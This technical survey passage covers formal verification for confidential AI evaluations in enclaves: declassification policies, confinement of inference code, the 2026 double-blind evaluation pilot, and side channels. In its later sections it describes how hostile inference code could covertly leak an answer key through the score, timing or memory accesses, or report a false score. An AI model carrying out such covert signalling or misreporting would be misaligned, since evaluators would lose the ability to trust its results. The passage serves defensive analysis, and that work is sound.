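Verdeca extends *separation logic*, in which each assertion also records which memory a piece of code may touch. This lets someone verify one thread without considering every step of the others. The security version, SecCSL, interprets assertions over two runs. The assertion `e :: low` means that e has the same value in both, and `e :: high` places no requirement on it. Public outputs must be low. Branch conditions and memory addresses must be low too, because Verdeca's threat model includes timing.

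Their opening example is the program that may publish an average of at least six secret inputs. One thread adds each new input to `sum` and increments `count`. Another thread does the following, simplified from the C:

```
lock()
if count >= 6:
    avg = sum / count
    assume(avg :: low)
    print(avg)
unlock()
```

Verdeca rejects `print(avg)` without the `assume`, because the average can differ between runs. The `assume` makes Verdeca treat `avg` as equal in both runs from that line on.

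**Step one** shows that nothing leaks except through these assumptions, much as gradual release confines leaks to marked releases. If an observation rules out a starting secret that was possible until then, some earlier `assume` must have been false for the pair consisting of the real run and the run from that secret. Like gradual release, this step does not limit what an assumption may reveal.

**Step two** audits each assumption against a policy that does not mention the program's variables. The policy refers to a history, tr, which here is the list of inputs received:

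length(tr) ≥ 6 ⇝ sum(tr) / length(tr) :: low

The condition stands before the arrow and the permitted release after it. An invariant connects the history to the program. Whenever no thread holds the lock, `count` = length(tr) and `sum` = sum(tr). The audit then has to prove two implications:

- **The condition holds.** The branch gives `count` ≥ 6, so length(tr) ≥ 6.
- **The policy covers the assumption.** The value `avg` equals sum(tr) / length(tr), which the policy makes low.

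If the programmer had tested `count >= 5`, step one would still succeed, but the audit would fail on the condition. If the programmer had assumed that the latest input was low, the audit would fail because the policy releases only the average.

Murray and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that a program in a small core language reveals only what its policy allows if it passes both steps. For C code, they trust Verdeca's implementation, the solver Z3, and the unverified functions that read inputs, take locks and print. Verdeca also treats integers as unbounded, so a separate check has to rule out overflow.

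### Four case studies, including training in an enclave

Murray and colleagues verified four programs. The proof ratio is the number of lines of proof, including specifications, per line of verified code.

| Program | Policy | Verified lines | Unverified lines | Proof ratio | Person-weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location service | Release noisy positions within a privacy budget | 210 | 124 | 1.9 | 3 |
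| Sealed-bid auction | Release the winning bid after the close | 187 | 79 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Wordle server | Tell each player only about their own guesses | 47 | 81 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| Private learning | Release a trained model within a privacy budget | 315 | 114 | 2.5 | 6 |

Wordle has the highest ratio because the program is short and its proof needs many lines of general facts about strings and lists. Adding a secret reserve price to the auction, and a policy for when the server may reveal that nobody met it, took another four person-days.

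The private learning program is closest to an AI evaluation. A client, which Murray and colleagues envisage running in an enclave, trains a linear model on sensitive records such as medical or income data, then sends out the updated parameters. In *federated learning*, a central server could average the parameters from many clients to train a shared model without pooling their data.

Training runs for N rounds. Each round adds random noise to the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the parameters) and uses a fixed amount ε of *privacy budget*, a running limit on how much the outputs may reveal about the records. The history tracks when starting parameters arrive, when a round uses budget, when the budget is replenished, and when the client releases parameters. The policy permits a release only if N rounds have run since the latest starting parameters arrived and the budget held at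 least N·ε before the first of those rounds.

This proof shows that the program uses the noise correctly, but not that the noise function produces the right distribution, which requires reasoning about probabilities. Verdeca also does not support floating-point arithmetic, so it is better suited to verifying the code that decides when to release a result than the arithmetic of a large model.

### Auditing the release of the score

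The same audit can enforce two clauses of the scoring policy, that the program releases the score only after all 1,000 questions and only once. Suppose the host can ask for the result at any time. The history needs three kinds of event: Loaded(T) when the test arrives, Answered(i, a) when the model picks option a for question i, and Released. Let matches(tr) be the number of logged answers that agree with the key in the logged test. The policy is:

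tr = Loaded(T), Answered(1, a₁), …, Answered(1000, a₁₀₀₀) ⇝ matches(tr) :: low

After a release, the history ends with Released and no longer has the required form, so the policy allows no second one. The release code could be:

```
if i == 1001 and not released:
    assert(tr has the required form)
    assume(matches(tr) :: low)
    assert(count :: low)
    released = true
    log_released()
    send(count)
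```

Murray and colleagues use this assert-assume-assert pattern to have Verdeca do the audit itself. The invariant is that the history contains i − 1 answers, that `count` equals matches(tr), and that `released` is true exactly when the history contains Released. If the programmer tests `i == 1000`, the first assertion fails. If the programmer forgets to set `released`, the invariant fails. If the program overwrites all its results with the result of question 1, `count` no longer equals matches(tr).

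The functions that load the test and call the model should log the raw data as events, which makes these functions part of the trusted base. If the program instead logged its own right-or-wrong marks, a dishonest version could overwrite the marks before logging them and still pass.

The scoring line must also change to `count = count + (a == key[i])` because Verdeca does not allow branches on secrets.

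"Only once" applies to a single execution. When the host restarts the enclave, the history starts empty again.

### When the host influences what comes out

Verdeca's attacker only watches, but an enclave's host can also interfere. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) discusses the one-line program `p = u * s`, where s is secret, p is public, and an attacker can change u. If u starts at 0, an attacker who only watches sees 0, but one who sets u to 1 can read s.

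The scoring program would have this flaw if it read the number of questions from host memory, because the host could set it to 1. A policy that requires the score to cover all 1,000 answers would catch this mistake, but one that allows "the score on the questions asked" would not.

Robust declassification, under which interfering gains an attacker nothing over watching, rules this out. Kanniwadi and Myers define it by borrowing a method from cryptography, in which one compares a real attacker with a weaker, ideal one. A program p satisfies it if

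for every attacker A there is a passive attacker A₀ such that ⟦p | A⟧ ≈ ⟦p | A₀⟧.

The double brackets stand for everything the program outputs and everything the attacker can reveal when the two run together. In the multiplication example, no passive attacker can reproduce what the active one reveals, so the program fails.

This condition suits the host, but it is too strict for the model owner, who is supposed to choose W. For example, an owner who submits a model that always answers A learns something that an owner with any other model does not. *Nonmalleable information flow* is a more suitable condition. Kanniwadi and Myers define it by letting the ideal attacker supply its own values but not *maul* data, which means changing it in a way that depends on values the attacker may be unable to read.

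In their example, Bob wins a sealed-bid auction by setting his bid to Alice's plus one without seeing hers. The scoring program would have a similar weakness if the evaluator encrypted each question separately, with its answer-key letter, and the enclave accepted the ciphertexts in any order. A host could copy the ciphertext of question 1 over the other 999. The host could not read the question, but the score would be 0 or 1,000 depending only on the model's answer to question 1. Authenticating the upload as a whole prevents this.

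Kanniwadi and Myers also give a type system with two special statements, one that declassifies secrets and one that *endorses* untrusted data, making the program trust it. They prove that an attacker against a well-typed program can do no more than an ideal attacker who supplies values at endorsements and reads values at declassifications. Reviewers therefore need to examine only those statements. Kanniwadi and Myers checked the whole development in Rocq, but for a small language instead of C. *The Duality of Information Flow* (2026) uses types to enforce robustness in a different way. In its password checker, a declassification that untrusted input has influenced can't affect the rest of the program.

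### C programs split across the enclave boundary

SGX programs often leave some functions outside the enclave, where the host runs them. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) verifies such partitions in Isabelle by comparing each one with a *reference*, the same program with every function inside the enclave.

Like the havocing host, Dongol's host controls every read of untrusted memory. It also chooses the return values of outside functions and the order and arguments of the commands it sends, and it may re-enter the enclave while an outside function is running. Dongol puts all these choices into a script that is part of the starting state, so a proof for every starting state covers every host.

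Dongol defines three properties:

- **Relative security:** every leak of the partition is also a leak of the reference.
- **Relative integrity:** every sequence of trusted inputs and answers that the host can cause in the partition is one it could also cause in the reference.
- **Relative robustness:** relative integrity holds, and the reference runs that reproduce a leak also reproduce the inputs and answers that went with it.

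A small lookup program illustrates integrity. The enclave stores a table in which the keys 11, 22, 33 and 44 have the values 1 to 4, and an outside function suggests which slot to read. If the enclave uses the suggestion unchecked, a host asked for key 33 can point to slot 0, and the program answers 1 where the reference answers 3. If the enclave checks that the suggested slot holds the key and searches the table itself when it doesn't, every answer matches the reference's. AutoCorres2, a tool that translates C into Isabelle definitions, supports the proof.

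Dongol also modelled published attacks and a one-time-password token:

| Program | What the host does | Properties that fail | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TLS client sample for SGX | Returns a pointer to a forged session, so the enclave encrypts data under the host's key | All three | Look up sessions by number in a table inside the enclave |
| Secret Network, a blockchain with SGX contracts | Runs a transfer as a simulation and sees whether it would succeed | Robustness only | Reveal the outcome only with proof that the network published the transfer |
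| Secret Network, with altered state | Also replaces the sender's balance with a chosen number, which reveals whether the secret amount is below it | All three | Also verify the stored balance |
| One-time-password token | Restores an old copy of the counter, so the token issues the same password twice | Integrity and robustness | Keep the counter's version number in replay-protected memory |

The Secret Network simulation attack shows why leaks and effects must be checked together. In the attack, the host learns the outcome of a transfer without committing it. The reference reveals the outcome when it commits the transfer, and it commits nothing when the host only simulates one, so separate checks of leaks and effects would both pass. A joint check fails because no single reference run reveals the outcome without committing the transfer.

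A scoring enclave could have the same flaw if it sent the score before recording the run. The host could stop the enclave between those two steps and collect scores that never counted toward the limit of five. Restoring an old run counter would repeat the token attack.

These guarantees are relative to a reference program that runs entirely inside the enclave, so a partition that sends out the answer key can still pass if the reference does too. A proof that the reference releases only the declared result has to come first. Dongol's C models of the attacks are short, at 106 to 125 lines each, and simplify the deployed systems. The proofs do not cover side channels or the compiler, and they do not guarantee that the enclave keeps running.

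### What the extra precision costs

A label checker, Verdeca and a general product-program proof give different verdicts on the same code:

| Program | Label checker | Verdeca | Product program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sends `key[1] - key[1]` | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Declassifies the whole key | Accepts | Rejects in the audit | Rejects |
| Overwrites the results, then releases their sum | Accepts | Rejects in the audit | Rejects |
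| Branches on whether an answer is correct | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

Verdeca rejects the branch because its running time could reveal the result. Product programs can handle such branches when timing is out of scope. *Modular Specification and Verification of Security Properties for Mainstream Languages* describes a kind of product program that a tool can construct automatically for any control flow, and that lets a proof treat each function separately.

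The Verdeca team needed about 13 person-weeks for 759 lines of C, or roughly 60 lines per person-week. Dongol's partition proofs take about four lines of Isabelle per line of loop-free C, and more for code with loops. Labels take far less work, and Inferno inferred them within minutes even for OpenSSL.

It makes sense to check labels on all code that handles secrets and use relational proofs only for the code that computes and releases the result. Banerjee and colleagues proposed a similar combination, with a type system for most of the program and relational verification for the parts that declassify. In the scoring program, those parts are perhaps 20 lines. A relational proof is most useful when a release depends on history, as with a run limit or privacy budget, because a reviewer can easily miss a mistake there. A partition proof is worthwhile only if some of the program's code or state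 is outside the enclave, such as a run counter on the host's disk.

Verifying an inference engine of 100,000 lines would take nearly 1,700 person-weeks at the Verdeca team's pace. But the scoring proof does not depend on what the engine computes, as long as `answer` meets the four conditions the proof assumes.

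## Confining inference code that is too large to verify

The scoring proof requires, among other things, that `answer`, the routine that runs the model, changes no variable except `a` and sends nothing. To check these two conditions, it is enough to show that no instruction in the inference engine can write outside the memory set aside for it, which doesn't require understanding how the engine works. A proof of this kind is called *confinement*. The engine may compute anything, and may even be buggy or hostile, but its results can leave only through a small piece of verified code, the *gate*.

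Confinement is easier to enforce than noninterference because it is a property of single runs. A program breaks the rule "only the gate writes to host memory" at one identifiable instruction, so a check before that instruction can prevent the violation. However, the rule does not restrict what data goes through the gate.

### Information release confinement

*Moat* could not handle programs of more than a few hundred machine instructions. In 2016, Sinha, Costa and colleagues, including all four of Moat's creators, presented a verifier called /CONFIDENTIAL in *A Design and Verification Methodology for Secure Isolated Regions*. It checks one fixed policy instead of Moat's general ones, which lets it scale to much larger programs.

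One approach splits an enclave program into an application, U, and a small runtime library, L. U contains all the program's logic and any third-party code. L provides U with four functions. `malloc` and `free` manage memory, `recv` brings in a message and decrypts it, and `send` encrypts a message and writes it to host memory.

The policy is *information release confinement*, or IRC. The host is the havocing host from *Moat*, which may overwrite ordinary memory before every step. Write mem_i[a] for the content of address a after step i. A run satisfies IRC if, for every step i + 1 that is neither a host move nor a call to `send`, and every address a outside the enclave,

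mem_(i+1)[a] = mem_i[a].

Sinha and colleagues give the example of a program that adds up a list of secret numbers and writes the total, with a label, into a fixed-size buffer without checking that the label fits. A long label overruns the buffer and can overwrite the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the function ends. Whoever supplies the label could then make the program copy its secrets to the host. If the program satisfies IRC, the hijacked code can still release data only by calling `send`, and the host gets ciphertext.

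### Checks on writes, calls and jumps

To establish IRC, /CONFIDENTIAL checks that U obeys these rules:

- **Writes** go only to U's own memory, never to the host's or to L's.
- **Reads** never touch L's memory, which holds the encryption keys. Standard encryption schemes lose their guarantees if a program encrypts a message that contains the key.
- **Calls** go to the start of a function in U or to one of L's four functions, and each function returns to the place that called it.
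- **Jumps** land on a real instruction in the same function, or on the start of another function.

The rules about calls and jumps are necessary because a program that could jump anywhere could skip the check that guards a write. It could also jump into the middle of an instruction. Intel instructions vary in length, so the processor would read the remaining bytes as a different instruction, which the verifier never examined.

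A special compiler inserts checks that enforce most of these rules while the program runs. Before a write, the program compares the address with the enclave's boundaries. It then checks a bitmap that records where U may write, with one bit for every eight bytes of memory. The compiler never marks a return address as writable. Another bitmap records where functions start, and the program checks it before any call whose target it computes at run time. If a check fails, the program stops.

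Writes to L's memory need no such checks, because L uses the processor's page permissions to lock that memory before returning control to U. The processor enforces those permissions for enclave pages even though the host controls the page tables. It can't enforce them for pages outside the enclave, so writes to host memory need explicit checks.

The checks slow the program down, so the compiler tries to leave out redundant ones, such as a check on a write to a local variable at a known address. A compiler bug could cause it to omit a necessary check and create a security hole. /CONFIDENTIAL examines the finished machine code so that it doesn't have to rely on the compiler. It adds an assertion to every write, call, return, jump and change of the stack pointer, and uses the solver Z3 to prove that the assertion can't fail.

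The verifier checks one function at a time. When a function calls another, the verifier assumes that the called function has changed everything marked as writable, which is the worst the rules allow. Each formula therefore covers one function, whereas *Moat*'s covered the whole program. /CONFIDENTIAL also needs no annotations, because it treats all of U's memory as secret.

Two theorems complete the argument. The first is that U obeys the rules if no assertion in any function can fail. The second is that the whole program satisfies IRC if U obeys the rules and L meets a short list of contracts. One contract requires `recv` to check that it is writing into U's writable memory.

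Sinha and colleagues tested /CONFIDENTIAL on three data-processing programs for a cloud service and three standard benchmarks:

| Program | Machine code | Assertions proved | Timed out | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UserUsage | 14 KB | 2,125 | 2 | 4 |
| IoVolumes | 17 KB | 2,391 | 2 | 0 |
| Revenue | 18 KB | 1,534 | 3 | 0 |
| lbm | 38 KB | 1,192 | 0 | 0 |
| astar | 115 KB | 6,468 | 2 | 0 |
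| bzip2 | 155 KB | 10,287 | 36 | 0 |

Z3 proved almost every assertion in under 20 seconds. About 0.2% of the assertions exceeded the 30-minute limit, most of them in a few very large functions. The four false alarms came from one function. The compiler had dropped a check there because the memory allocator stops the program if it runs out of memory, and a verifier that analyzes one function at a time can't take that into account.

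The theorem requires every assertion to hold, so bzip2 has no proof because the solver timed out on 36 of its 10,323 assertions. Only lbm passed completely, in roughly three hours on a 12-core machine. For the other programs, a developer would have to give the solver extra lemmas or make the compiler keep more of its checks. The inserted checks slowed the data-processing programs by 15% on average.

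The result has three other gaps. Sinha and colleagues assume that L meets its contracts, arguing that it is small enough to verify once for all programs. They assume a single thread. They exclude side and covert channels, and point out that the number and timing of `send` calls could reveal secrets.

An inference engine is much larger than bzip2. By a rough extrapolation from the speed of the lbm proof, verifying 100 MB of machine code would take about 11 months on the same machine. The work divides well among many machines because the functions are independent. GPUs are a harder problem because they do most of a large model's arithmetic and write to memory without executing any of the instructions that /CONFIDENTIAL checks.

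### Deflection checks code that one party may not see

Running /CONFIDENTIAL on a program requires its machine code. A model owner may refuse to share the code of its inference engine because the code could reveal the model's architecture and the company's optimisations. An evaluator who sees only a hash of the code cannot tell whether the code obeys the rules.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Confidential Attestation*, propose to do the checking inside the enclave. The system is called Deflection in the later version by Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *Practical and Efficient in-Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance*. It works as follows:

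1. The enclave starts with only a small public program, the *bootstrap*, which contains a loader and a verifier. Both parties can read its source code and check its hash through attestation.
2. The owner of the secret program compiles it with a compiler that inserts checks and lists every address that a computed jump may target. The owner encrypts the result and uploads it.
3. The bootstrap decrypts the program and follows every path through its instructions from the entry point. It confirms that the right check accompanies each write, each change of the stack pointer and each computed jump, and that no jump can bypass a check. If anything is missing, it rejects the program.
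4. The bootstrap fills in the real memory boundaries and jump addresses, and starts the program.

The idea comes from *proof-carrying code*, in which a supplier attaches a formal proof to a program so that the recipient needs to run only a small checker. Such a proof can be 1,000 times as large as the program. Deflection replaces the proof with the inserted checks and the list of jump targets, which a simple scan can verify. As with /CONFIDENTIAL, a faulty or malicious compiler can't break the guarantee, but Deflection is less flexible because it has no solver to show that a missing check was unnecessary.

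On average, these checks slowed programs by about 10%. Adding a check that stops the program if the host interrupts it suspiciously often raised the average slowdown to about 20%. A small neural-network benchmark slowed by 20% without the interrupt check and 23% with it.

The loader and verifier total about 1,300 lines, but the parties also have to trust a 9,100-line disassembler, a 33,000-line C library and other dependencies. Nobody has proved this code correct. Liu and colleagues cite earlier proofs, including those for /CONFIDENTIAL, to argue that their rules are sufficient, and suggest that existing tools could verify the verifier. Their prototype reserves only 64 MB of enclave memory for data, whereas 8 billion 16-bit weights take up 16 GB.

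Liu and colleagues describe one use that closely resembles the scoring program. A drug company wants to use a secret algorithm to search a hospital's patient records for trial candidates. The company receives the result, so encrypting the output does not protect the hospital. Deflection's version of `send` therefore counts its calls and works only once. It also limits the length of the result, for example to eight bits, and pads the message to a fixed size.

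### A gate for the score

The scoring program also needs a gate that limits content. The model owner can decrypt messages addressed to it, so with /CONFIDENTIAL's `send` a hostile engine could mail it the whole answer key. The parties can instead confine everything that handles W and T, and give it a gate that accepts one integer from 0 to 1,000, once, and releases it at a fixed time:

```
result = 0
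locked = false

submit(x):                  # the confined code may call this
    if not locked and x is an integer from 0 to 1000:
        result = x
        locked = true

at the deadline:            # the confined code cannot trigger this
    send_to_both(encrypt(result written with four digits))
    shut down
```

Let g(W, T) be the number that the confined code submits, however the code computes it, or 0 if it submits nothing valid. The theorem for the model owner has the same form as before, with g in place of the score. For all W, T and T′, if pub(W, T) = pub(W, T′) and g(W, T) = g(W, T′), then obs_M(W, T) = obs_M(W, T′).

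Until the deadline, confinement keeps anything from leaving the enclave. At the deadline, the gate sends a message that depends only on `result`, and then the enclave shuts down. Two runs with the same result therefore look the same to the model owner. The evaluator's theorem follows in the same way. The host sees one message of fixed length at a fixed time, whatever the result. These arguments don't depend on the model, so the parties could replace the engine without redoing them, as long as the new engine passes the confinement check.

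The gate sends a default value of 0 when the confined code submits nothing, which removes a small leak. Otherwise, the host would see that nothing was sent, and hostile code could signal one bit by choosing whether to submit a value. Crashes create the same problem. In /CONFIDENTIAL, a failed check stops the whole enclave program, including L, so the gate would have to run separately from the engine to survive the engine's crashes.

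The deadline prevents a much larger leak. If the confined code could choose which second of an hour to release the score in, its choice among 3,600 times could convey 11.8 bits, more than the score itself carries. The host can't read the score, but it can note the release time and pass it on to the model owner. Liu and colleagues try to limit how much code can signal through system calls and message sizes, and in the earlier version the `send` function can also space its messages evenly.

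The parties have to set the deadline from public facts, such as the number of questions and the size of the model, and allow enough time for the slowest honest run. Most runs will therefore finish early and wait. If the host controls the clock, it can make the deadline arrive early and spoil the result, but it still receives only one message from the gate.

### What the confined code can still choose

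The theorem is about g, and the confined code decides what g is, so g may not be the score. A hostile engine could ignore the model and report the first four letters of the answer key as a base-four number, with A as 0, B as 1, C as 2 and D as 3. If the key begins D, C, B, A, the engine reports 3 × 64 + 2 × 16 + 1 × 4 + 0 = 228. Blind guessing scores about 250, so 228 would look like a weak model's score. Five letters would not fit, since they would need 1,024 different values. Over five runs, the model owner could learn 20 answers this way. Only the gate's capacity, about ten bits per run, limits the leak.

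The engine could also report 900 for every test, which would reveal nothing about the test but would give the evaluator a false result. Liu and colleagues state that their system does not guarantee that the hidden program computes correctly.

The parties can get a stronger guarantee by confining only the inference engine and keeping the answer key, the scoring loop and the gate on the verified side. The engine then receives only the weights and one question at a time, and returns a letter. The relational proof for the scoring loop applies in this design, so the number released is the number of returned letters that match the key.

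An engine that remembers earlier questions could still leak a secret through the total score. If it can answer most questions correctly, it could read a secret from question 1 and then get enough later questions wrong to make the total encode that secret. Resetting the engine's working memory after each question prevents this, because each answer then depends only on W and the current question. The weights can stay in read-only memory, so the engine need not load them again. Any random numbers must be the same in the two runs that the proof compares.

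The loop also needs a limit on how long the engine may take. A limit in seconds for each question would be dangerous because the host can slow the enclave down. A host working with the model owner could make 999 questions time out and learn the result of the remaining one from the score. A limit on the number of tokens avoids this. If a hostile engine hangs without producing tokens, the loop never submits a score and the gate releases 0.

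| What the parties confine | What they have to prove correct | What the released number is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Every line, including the engine | The score of the model as specified |
| The engine, reset after each question | The scoring loop and the gate | The number of the engine's answers that match the key |
| The engine and the scoring loop | The gate | Any number from 0 to 1,000 that the code chooses |

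Confining the engine alone looks like the best compromise for a multiple-choice test, because it adds only about 20 lines to what the parties must verify. In each of these cases, the gate does not stop code from signalling to the host through the memory addresses it uses.

In a virtual-machine enclave, a verified kernel could provide the isolation instead of checks inserted in the code. Sinha and colleagues note that their approach also works when a hypervisor provides the isolation. With seL4, for example, the engine could run in one partition and the gate in another, and the kernel would provably limit the flows between them. But seL4's proof holds only if devices do not access memory directly, so it would have to be extended before the engine could use a GPU.

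### The double-blind evaluation pilots

Organisations that have tried evaluations in enclaves have so far relied on code review rather than confinement proofs. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The pilot used the small model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's secret model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret test.

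Both sides read and approved all the code before it ran, so the evaluator saw the model's architecture and, as Beers and Toner report, Anthropic saw the evaluation code. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds of computing. It let the organisations practise approving a computation together, though it protected no real secrets.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced an evaluation with real secrets on both sides. Its partners were OpenMined, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the industry consortium MLCommons, and AVERI, an AI auditing institute (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). According to the technical report by Trask and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, ran on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU in an Intel TDX virtual machine in Google's cloud. AVERI used prompts that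 no model had ever processed, from a reserve set of MLCommons' safety benchmark AILuminate. The prompts covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts.

Google did not want to reveal all of its inference code, so the parties could not read everything as they had in 2024. Trask and colleagues describe a compromise based on *allow-lists*. A model's code is mostly calls to standard operations in open-source libraries, such as adding two arrays of numbers. If the secret parts call only operations on an agreed list, and none of those operations sends data anywhere, the secret parts can't send data either. The owner submits its code with the secret parts blacked out, and a tool attests that those parts use only operations from the list. The same method can hide an evaluator's code from the model owner. OpenMined's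 software PySyft runs the program only after both parties have approved it.

This is an informal version of confinement, and it is weaker than checking every write because it relies on the listed operations behaving as documented. Much of a machine-learning library is compiled code, where a memory error can make a harmless-looking operation write to the wrong place. Deflection's verifier would check each of that operation's writes, at least for code that runs on the CPU.

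The pilot also applied the method only partly. Running the model with only open-source operations would have taken too much engineering work, so some of Google's own routines remained, and the parties could not inspect or allow-list all of the code. Trask and colleagues write that AVERI knew this and accepted it.

Two further disclosed limits concern attestation. First, Google publishes the source code and expected hashes for the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't rebuild it and get the same hash because the build uses private signing keys. Second, Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report.

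Google therefore owned the model, ran the host and vouched for the enclave. The evaluators' protection has to hold against a party that combines all three roles and sees everything the model owner and the host can see. If Google's attestation service accepted a false report, AVERI could have sent its prompts to a machine that was not running the agreed software. The cryptography supports the encryption and the signed report, but it doesn't show what the uninspected code does. Isaac and colleagues therefore overstate the guarantee when they write that Google can "cryptographically verify" that the test data and the model both remain private.

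A confinement proof would replace some of the pilot's assumptions and leave others untouched:

| Claim | Basis in the 2026 pilot | Effect of a confinement proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hidden code sends nothing out | Allow-lists for part of the code, trust in Google for the rest | Replaces both, for all code the proof covers |
| Only agreed results leave the enclave | Both parties review and approve the program | Reduces the review to the gate and the checker |
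| The enclave runs the agreed software | A report that Google's services sign and verify, and builds that outsiders can't reproduce | None |
| The processor and GPU keep their memory private | Trust in Intel and NVIDIA | None |

Having less code to review could matter a great deal in practice. Trask and colleagues say that the main obstacle to evaluations with secret weights and test data is now the human work of legal agreements and code review, not computation.

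Even a perfect gate would have had to release a lot of data in this pilot, because AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and its staff graded them, whereas the general design sends the evaluator aggregate results. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, so the wider release did not expose the test to the model owner, but it gave the evaluator far more than a score. At 3.3 million bits per run, hostile code that encoded the weights in its answers could copy an 8-billion-parameter model in about 39,000 runs, compared with 13 billion runs if it had to use exact scores.

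## Removing memory-access and timing leaks

Confinement stops an inference engine from writing outside its own memory, but the host can still observe which memory pages the engine touches and how long it runs. A hostile engine could use the first five letters of the answer key to choose which of 1,024 pages to read. That single read would leak ten bits to the host, as much as the whole score. An honest engine can accidentally leak information the same way through its table lookups.

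To rule this out, the proof adds these effects to what the observer sees and establishes noninterference again for the larger view.

### The constant-time condition

A program's *leakage trace* is a list of events from one run. It usually has an entry for:

- every branch, recording which way the program went
- every memory access, recording the address but not the value
- every instruction whose duration depends on its operands, as division does on many processors, recording those operands

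Let leak(W, T) be the trace of a run on weights W and test T. The premise of the host's formula is still that the two runs have the same public facts, but the formula now has a second conclusion, leak(W, T) = leak(W′, T′). Code is *constant-time* if this second conclusion follows from the premise.

The name "constant-time" is misleading, because the running time may still vary. A test with more questions takes longer, and so does a run on a busy machine. The condition requires only that secrets don't affect the running time. Equal traces give equal times if the processor's timing depends only on the trace and on things the host already knows, which is a large assumption about the hardware.

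The score does not appear in the premise, so the host must not learn from timing whether an answer was right. The line `if a == key[i]: count = count + 1` therefore fails, while the branch-free version that Verdeca required, `count = count + (a == key[i])`, passes. Branches that depend only on W are harmless if the host works with the model owner, but an evaluator working with the host could use them to learn about the weights.

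Some leakage models record less than the exact address, such as only the 64-byte cache line or the 4,096-byte page, so they accept more programs. For example, the cache-line model allows any pattern of reads from a table that fits inside one cache line. A page-level model should still include branches, because a host can combine page numbers with exact instruction counts to work out which function is running. A proof about full addresses and branches also covers the coarser models.

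### One table lookup, two versions

Suppose the program has a table of eight entries and a secret index s from 0 to 7. The obvious lookup is:

```
r = table[s]
```

The trace contains the address of entry s. With s = 2 and s = 5 the traces differ, so the code fails the condition. The constant-time version reads everything:

```
r = 0
for j in 0..7:
    mask = ones_if_equal(j, s)     # all 1 bits if j equals s, otherwise all 0 bits
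    r = r | (table[j] & mask)
```

Every run goes through the loop eight times and reads entries 0 to 7 in order, whatever the value of s. The mask zeroes every entry except the wanted one, so r ends up as table[s]. Register values differ between runs, but they are not part of the trace.

The proof is easier than the one for the score because the only invariant needed when the program runs alongside its copy is j = j′, which doesn't describe the contents of r. The condition forces both runs to take the same branches, so the copies stay aligned, and a verifier only has to check before each branch and memory access that they agree on the branch condition or address. ct-verif, built for cryptographic code, automates this check for LLVM code.

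Reading every entry takes eight reads instead of one. The extra reads hardly matter for a table of eight entries, but some tables in a language model have hundreds of thousands.

### How activation functions gave away weights

A neural network mostly multiplies and adds in an order that depends on its architecture rather than its weights. But Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) found, in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, that the activation functions applied between the multiplications can leak information about the weights. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by their weights, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function such as the exponential or the sigmoid.

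The enclave ran on Intel SGX and used TensorFlow Microlite, a version of Google's machine-learning library for small devices. The exponential function came from SGX's C library and has 11 ways to return. If a neuron's sum is above about 88.7, the result is too large for a 32-bit number, and the function returns after 17 instructions. For very negative sums it returns after 18, and for ordinary sums it runs more instructions. An SGX host can interrupt an enclave after every instruction, so it can count the instructions and tell which path the function took for each neuron.

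The path reveals the range of the neuron's sum. Because the sum is linear in the weights, an attacker who knows the inputs can work out the weights from enough of these ranges. The test network had 11 inputs and 100 neurons in its first layer. Spielman and colleagues recovered all 1,200 weights and biases of that layer, with an average error below 1% after about 20 queries per weight, though the worst estimates took more queries to converge. They recovered only partial information from deeper layers, because an attacker has less control over the inputs to those layers. They did not test a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

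In the scoring arrangement, the evaluator chooses the inputs, so the risk to W comes from an evaluator working with the host. The evaluator sends text rather than arbitrary numbers, which makes the attack harder. Even on the small test network, 1,200 parameters at 20 queries each would take 24,000 queries, but five runs of 1,000 questions provide only 5,000. However, these obstacles are specific to one attack, and the leak is easy to remove.

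A second test network used the sigmoid, and there the leak came from TensorFlow's own code. It returns 1 immediately for sums above about 16.6 and uses a shorter formula below −9, so a safe mathematics library underneath would not have helped. Spielman and colleagues then checked other frameworks for memory accesses or branches that depend on the data:

| Framework | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
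| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TensorFlow Microlite in SGX, compiled without optimisation | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Microlite in SGX, compiled for small size | No leak found | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow on an ordinary CPU | No leak found | No leak found | No leak found | No leak found |
| PyTorch | No leak found | Not applicable | Leaks | Depends on the processor |

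The cleaner results are mostly a side effect of optimizing for speed. Fast libraries process many numbers at once with vector instructions, which work badly with branches. PyTorch's softmax, for example, is regular if the processor reports support for these instructions and irregular otherwise. Inside SGX, that information typically comes from the host, which could falsify it to select the leaky version.

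### How tokenizers gave away text

The test data is exposed even earlier, in the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered word fragments that the model reads. Lee, Wang and colleagues explain the problem for the most common type of tokenizer in *OTRO* (2026). This tokenizer splits each word into characters and looks each one up in a vocabulary table. It then looks up neighbouring pairs in a second table of permitted merges, joins the pair with the highest priority, and repeats until no pair can be joined. Given " BPE", it ends with the fragments " B" and "PE".

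The tokenizer's tables stay at the same addresses for as long as the server runs. The addresses it reads in one round show which pairs it considered, and those in the next round show which pair it joined. A host that knows the layout can reconstruct the text from these addresses. Lee and colleagues describe TDXRay, an earlier attack that did this to an unmodified virtual machine on Intel TDX, producing prompts with more than 90% similarity to the originals.

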